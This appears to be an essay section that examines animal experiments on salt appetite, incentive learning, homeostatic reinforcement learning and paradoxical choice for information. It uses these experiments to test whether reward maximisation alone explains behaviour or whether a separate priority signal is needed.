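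As with the forager, learning from past reward alone doesn't predict this. Suppose the salt solution has a reward of −1, so that after many pairings the lever also has a value of −1. A temporal-difference learner should still avoid the lever when it first appears in the new state. The later presentations in this test couldn't make the lever attractive either, because no solution followed them. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a reward of 0 each time, its value would rise to −0.5, then −0.25, but never above 0.

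Adding the body's condition to the learner's state isn't enough. "Salt lever while short of salt" would then be a new situation that the learner had never experienced. The learner might start with a value of 0 or carry over the old −1, and neither value would lead it to approach the lever.

The experiment was small, and Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a piece of metal can be attractive. They also found that the salt lever lost much of its attraction after the rats had been free to drink salt solution for five days. This is weaker evidence than the first approach, because the rats had been drinking a more dilute solution as they recovered and could have learned that salt was becoming less pleasant, although they had not tasted the strongest solution since the day they liked it. Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic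 control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes it as the only food known to act as either a punishment or a reward depending on the animal's bodily condition.

### Rescaling a value or working it out again

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed that the body adjusts a learned value at the moment the animal meets the cue. They add a positive number κ (kappa) to the usual equation. In one version it multiplies the reward r that the animal associates with the cue:

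pull of the cue = κr + γV(s′)

In the other version it shifts the reward up or down:

pull of the cue = r + log κ + γV(s′)

If the animal's condition hasn't changed since training, κ is 1 and both versions give the ordinary learned value. If r is −1 for the salt lever, V(s′) is 0, and a shortage of salt raises κ to 10, the first version gives −10, which would make the rat even more averse to the lever. The second gives −1 + 2.3 = 1.3, so the rat approaches it. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the second version for salt.

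The first version could instead have allowed κ to be negative, but that would reverse the animal's ranking. Suppose three solutions have rewards of −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying by −1 makes the most unpleasant one the best, whereas adding 4 gives 3, 2 and 1 and keeps them in order. Each appetite also has its own κ, so a shortage of salt doesn't change the value of the sugar lever.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out a difficulty with this model, which Berridge had helped to design. A stored value of −1 doesn't record whether it came from salt or from an electric shock. To apply the κ for salt to the right lever, the rat must know that this lever predicts salt. But if it knows that, it has no need to adjust the old value. It can predict the outcome and work out what that outcome is worth now. Leaving out later rewards, the calculation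 is

value of the lever = Σ P(outcome given the lever) × worth(outcome, condition of the body)

With the forager's payoffs from earlier, the salt lever's payoff rises from −1 to 3 when the rat becomes short of salt, while the sugar lever's stays at 1.

This account doesn't fully explain the 3. The rats had only unpleasant memories of strong salt, so they could not have looked up its new worth, and Dayan and Berridge say that nobody had yet described a full procedure for computing it. In an experiment they cite, rats without a neocortex, the brain's outer layer, also revalued what they had learned about salt, so the computation can't require much reasoning. Evolution may have built in a link between a shortage of sodium and the taste of salt. *Reward Bases* offers a simpler mechanism, in which the animal learns a separate prediction for each type of reward and its bodily condition determines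 how much each prediction counts. A rat that has learned that a lever means salt then needs only a new weight for salt.

The bodily variable could count as a priority signal or only as part of the state. Dayan and Berridge treat the animal's motivational condition as part of its overall circumstances. If a fixed rule sets the value of salt from the body's condition, a defender of the sufficiency claim can accept everything the rats did without giving up the claim, as in the forager's case. The same is true of the weights in *Reward Bases*, provided the rule for setting them doesn't change.

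The variable would be more than an ordinary input if it put salt ahead of other things no matter what the rat had to give up. The experiment can't settle this, because the rats gave up nothing by going to the lever. They also gained nothing, since the lever wasn't salty and pressing it had never produced salt. Dayan and Berridge think such responses would probably have continued even if the animals had lost sugar as a result. If so, the rats would have differed from a reward maximiser, which would have stopped, given time to learn. A built-in tendency to approach whatever predicts a needed food could still serve animals well outside the laboratory, where the food is usually near the cue.

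Drugs are a harder case for the sufficiency claim. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats learned that one cue preceded a second, which preceded sugar. If sugar has a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the first cue is worth 0.9 and the second 1. If amphetamine then doubles κ, the model predicts that the second cue's pull rises to 2 while the first cue's stays at 0.9, because only the second comes directly before the sugar. Recordings from the ventral pallidum, a brain region that carries motivational signals, fitted this pattern, and the response to the sugar did not grow in the same way. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an animal can want something more strongly without expecting to like it more. On that reading, κ changes which cue governs behaviour without changing the reward the animal predicts, which nearly fits the definition of a priority signal. But it would be a faulty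 signal, which Zhang and colleagues use to explain addiction, so it does not support the idea that overriding one's preferences is a mark of intelligence.

### Learning what food is worth when hungry

Rats are much slower to adjust when they have to work for food. *Animal emotion* describes an experiment that Bernard Balleine published in 1992. While the rats were not hungry, he trained them to press a lever for one of two new foods, protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution. He then made some of them hungry and tested all the rats without giving them food, so that only what they had already learned could affect how much they pressed. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. But rats that had eaten one of these foods while hungry before the test did adjust their pressing to its new value.

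The same thing happens with other needs. According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, rats that learned while hungry to perform one action for pellets and another for sugar solution favoured the solution when thirsty only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Similarly, rats trained to press a lever for food while hungry do not press less when full until they have eaten the food while full.

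Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, attribute such results to two processes through which needs like hunger control actions. In one, cues the animal associates with food affect how vigorously it acts. In the other, called incentive learning, the animal learns by eating or drinking how good something is in a given state of need, and later uses that knowledge to decide whether to work for it.

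Incentive learning doesn't require a change in the reward function. Food is presumably more rewarding to a hungry rat from its first mouthful, but until then the rat lacked an estimate of how rewarding it would be. Tasting supplies the estimate or, as de Font-Reaulx might put it, evidence of the food's value. Rigoli similarly treats food as an innate reward whose worth depends on the animal's condition, and gives learning a key role in finding out when it is worth more. The rat that presses harder after tasting has therefore changed a derived preference. This fits the sufficiency claim well, except that the rat may miss some available reward until it tastes the food.

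The salt experiment and the lever-pressing experiments are compatible because they test different behaviour. Approaching a cue is a direct response to what it predicts, whereas pressing a lever for food is a means to an end and seems to depend on a record of how good the food has been. A rat newly short of salt might rush to a lever that has always preceded salt, yet fail to repeat an action that used to earn it. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier studies that found this kind of failure with salt itself, so the contrast isn't simply between salt and other foods. They also cite a study in which rats short of sodium immediately pressed harder on a lever they associated with salt. That lever was both a cue for salt and a means of getting it, and its attraction as a cue may have been enough to make the rats press harder.

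Dayan and Berridge discuss another explanation, which Dayan had proposed with Nathaniel Daw and Yael Niv. A rat may have two estimates of what pressing is worth, one from habit and one from predicting what the press will bring, and act on whichever is less uncertain. Suppose the habit-based estimate is 1, with a likely error of 1, and the prediction is 3, with a likely error of 2 because the rat has never been this hungry. The rat then acts on the habit-based estimate. After it has tasted the food, the likely error of the prediction falls to 0.5, so the rat acts on the prediction instead. Approaching a cue doesn't require the rat to judge whether its own action will produce the food, so the prediction may be certain enough from the start.

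If this is right, uncertainty determines which estimate governs behaviour, much as a priority signal would. But both are estimates of the same reward, and an agent that maximises reward has good reason to trust the more reliable one. The evidence doesn't yet favour this explanation over one based on two separate systems. Drugs that block dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, weaken the pull of cues but leave rats able to learn from tasting, which suggests that the mechanisms at least partly differ.

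### Reward as the reduction of need

These experiments leave open why salt should be rewarding in one condition and punishing in another. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, answer by defining reward as the meeting of a bodily need. As *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* explains, their model represents the body's condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each quantity the body regulates, such as sodium or temperature. The animal's drive D is its distance from the ideal point, and the reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces that distance:

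r = D(before) − D(after)

The setpoints for savings and fitness that Juechems and Summerfield describe work the same way, but a bodily setpoint is easier to measure and harder for the animal to lower at will.

Suppose the ideal amount of sodium is 10 units and a mouthful of salty food adds 3.

| Sodium before | Sodium after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
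| 9 | 12 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The same mouthful punishes a rat with plenty of sodium and rewards one that is short of it, under a single unchanging rule.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking this reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable. The main step is short. If D₀ is the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at later steps, the discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

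Collecting the terms for each drive gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping its future drives as small as possible, with nearer ones counting for more. Without discounting (γ = 1), the rewards would add up to the difference between the first drive and the last, so a rat that would end up well fed would have no reason to eat sooner.

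The result also means that such an animal would not gain by starving itself to enjoy relieving its hunger. Suppose it lets its drive rise from 0 to 3 and then brings it back to 0. It receives −3 followed by 3, and with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the total is −3 + 2.7 = −0.3, which is less than the 0 it would have received by keeping its drive at 0.

Some evidence from the brain fits the model. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports recordings from dopamine neurons in rats as they tasted salt. When the rats had enough sodium, the neurons' activity fell below its usual level and the rats licked less. When the rats were short of sodium, they licked vigorously, and the neurons responded more strongly to salt than they had to sugar. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies Keramati and Gutkin's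 theory to responses of this kind. The activity of these neurons does not measure reward directly, but it changed in the direction expected if reward is the reduction of a need.

If reward is defined as the reduction of a bodily need, a theorist can specify it before watching the animal. This was the best answer to the charge that the sufficiency claim relies on rewards fitted to behaviour afterwards. The definition doesn't by itself explain why the rats first approached the salt lever. It makes salt valuable to a salt-depleted rat once the salt has reached its body, but the rat still has to predict that effect from a taste it has only ever disliked. The model also doesn't obviously cover behaviour that meets no bodily need.

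### News that changes nothing

In a 1951 experiment, Wyckoff gave pigeons a white key to peck. During some periods pecking produced food every 30 seconds, and during others it produced none. The pigeons could also step on a pedal, which turned the key red in the good periods and green in the bad ones. The pedal had no effect on the food, but they soon learned to step on it. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues, 2022) reviews this work and reports that animals will even sacrifice some of their reward for such information. Pigeons and starlings choose an option that signals at once whether food is coming, even when it gives 80% less food than one where they must wait to find out. Monkeys give up water for advance signals about how much they will get.

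Rats give up less food than birds do for early information about the outcome. Ojeda, Murphy and Kacelnik, in *Paradoxical choice in rats*, found that rats gave up as much as 20% of their food for this information but changed their preference when the loss reached 60%. *An associability decay model of paradoxical choice* says that rats, unlike pigeons, don't systematically choose the informative option when it yields less food. The finding that rats will give up any food for early information is therefore less secure than the finding for birds.

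A reward maximiser with accurate estimates would not give up any food to learn early whether food is coming. Suppose both options give food half the time, but only one signals the outcome in advance. The signal for food is worth 1 and the signal for no food is worth 0, so the informative option is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, the same as the uninformative option.

According to the conditioned reinforcement hypothesis, the signal for food becomes rewarding because food follows it, and the signal for no food discourages the animal less than the signal for food encourages it. In the same example, good news is 0.5 better than expected and bad news is 0.5 worse. If the animal gives bad news only half its proper weight, the option gains 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. A pigeon that accepts 80% less food must be estimating even less accurately. If it chooses a 10% chance of food with news over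 a 50% chance without, it may be comparing a signal that is always followed by food with one that is followed by food half the time, and ignoring how rarely the better signal appears.

According to the information hypothesis, reducing uncertainty is rewarding in itself. An even chance of food has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a more predictable outcome has less. The following figures show how much each bit of information must be worth, in portions of food, for the animal to be indifferent between the informative option and an uninformative one that gives food half the time.

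| Food given up for news | Chance of food with news | Uncertainty removed | Break-even worth of a bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.97 bits | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.72 bits | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.85 |

A rat that gives up 20% of its expected food for information, but refuses to give up 60%, would value one bit of information at between 0.10 and 0.42 of a portion of food. A pigeon that gives up 80% would value it at more than 0.85 of a portion.

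Ajuwon and colleagues tried to separate the two hypotheses with 24 rats. Both options gave food half the time after the same delay. In the first treatment, different sounds signalled food and no food as soon as a rat chose the informative option. In the second, a sound signalled food and silence meant no food. In the third, a sound signalled no food and silence meant food. If only a signal for food can reinforce a choice, the third treatment should not have produced a preference. The rats came to prefer the informative option in all three treatments, though more slowly in the third.

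This favours the information hypothesis, but not decisively. In the third treatment, silence after choosing the informative option reliably preceded food, so silence could have become a conditioned reinforcer. Silence is less noticeable than a sound, which would explain the slower learning. Earlier results with pigeons also pointed against the hypothesis. In several experiments, pigeons did not keep seeking information when only bad news was signalled. Another did not find that pigeons seek information most when the odds are even, as they should if they value each bit of information equally. Ajuwon and colleagues think both mechanisms may be at work. The two options in their experiment gave equal amounts of food, so it doesn't show how much food either mechanism would lead a rat to give up.

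On the conditioned reinforcement account, reward trains the animal, but the animal does not end up collecting as much reward as it could. This account therefore supports the distinction between a training signal and an optimisation target. Under the information hypothesis, a defender of reward maximisation can say that the animal is maximising after all, if its reward includes information as well as food. The defender then has to give up the idea that food alone explains the behaviour, and should estimate the value of one bit of information from one set of choices before predicting another. A reward for information could easily have evolved, since outside the laboratory an animal that learns early whether food is coming can usually act on that knowledge.

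The pigeons also come close to showing what a defender of priority signals needs, a signal that keeps attracting an animal's attention however little reward it has brought. But the rats that stopped giving up food for information when the loss became too large were weighing one against the other, and a pigeon that accepts an 80% loss may only value the information more.
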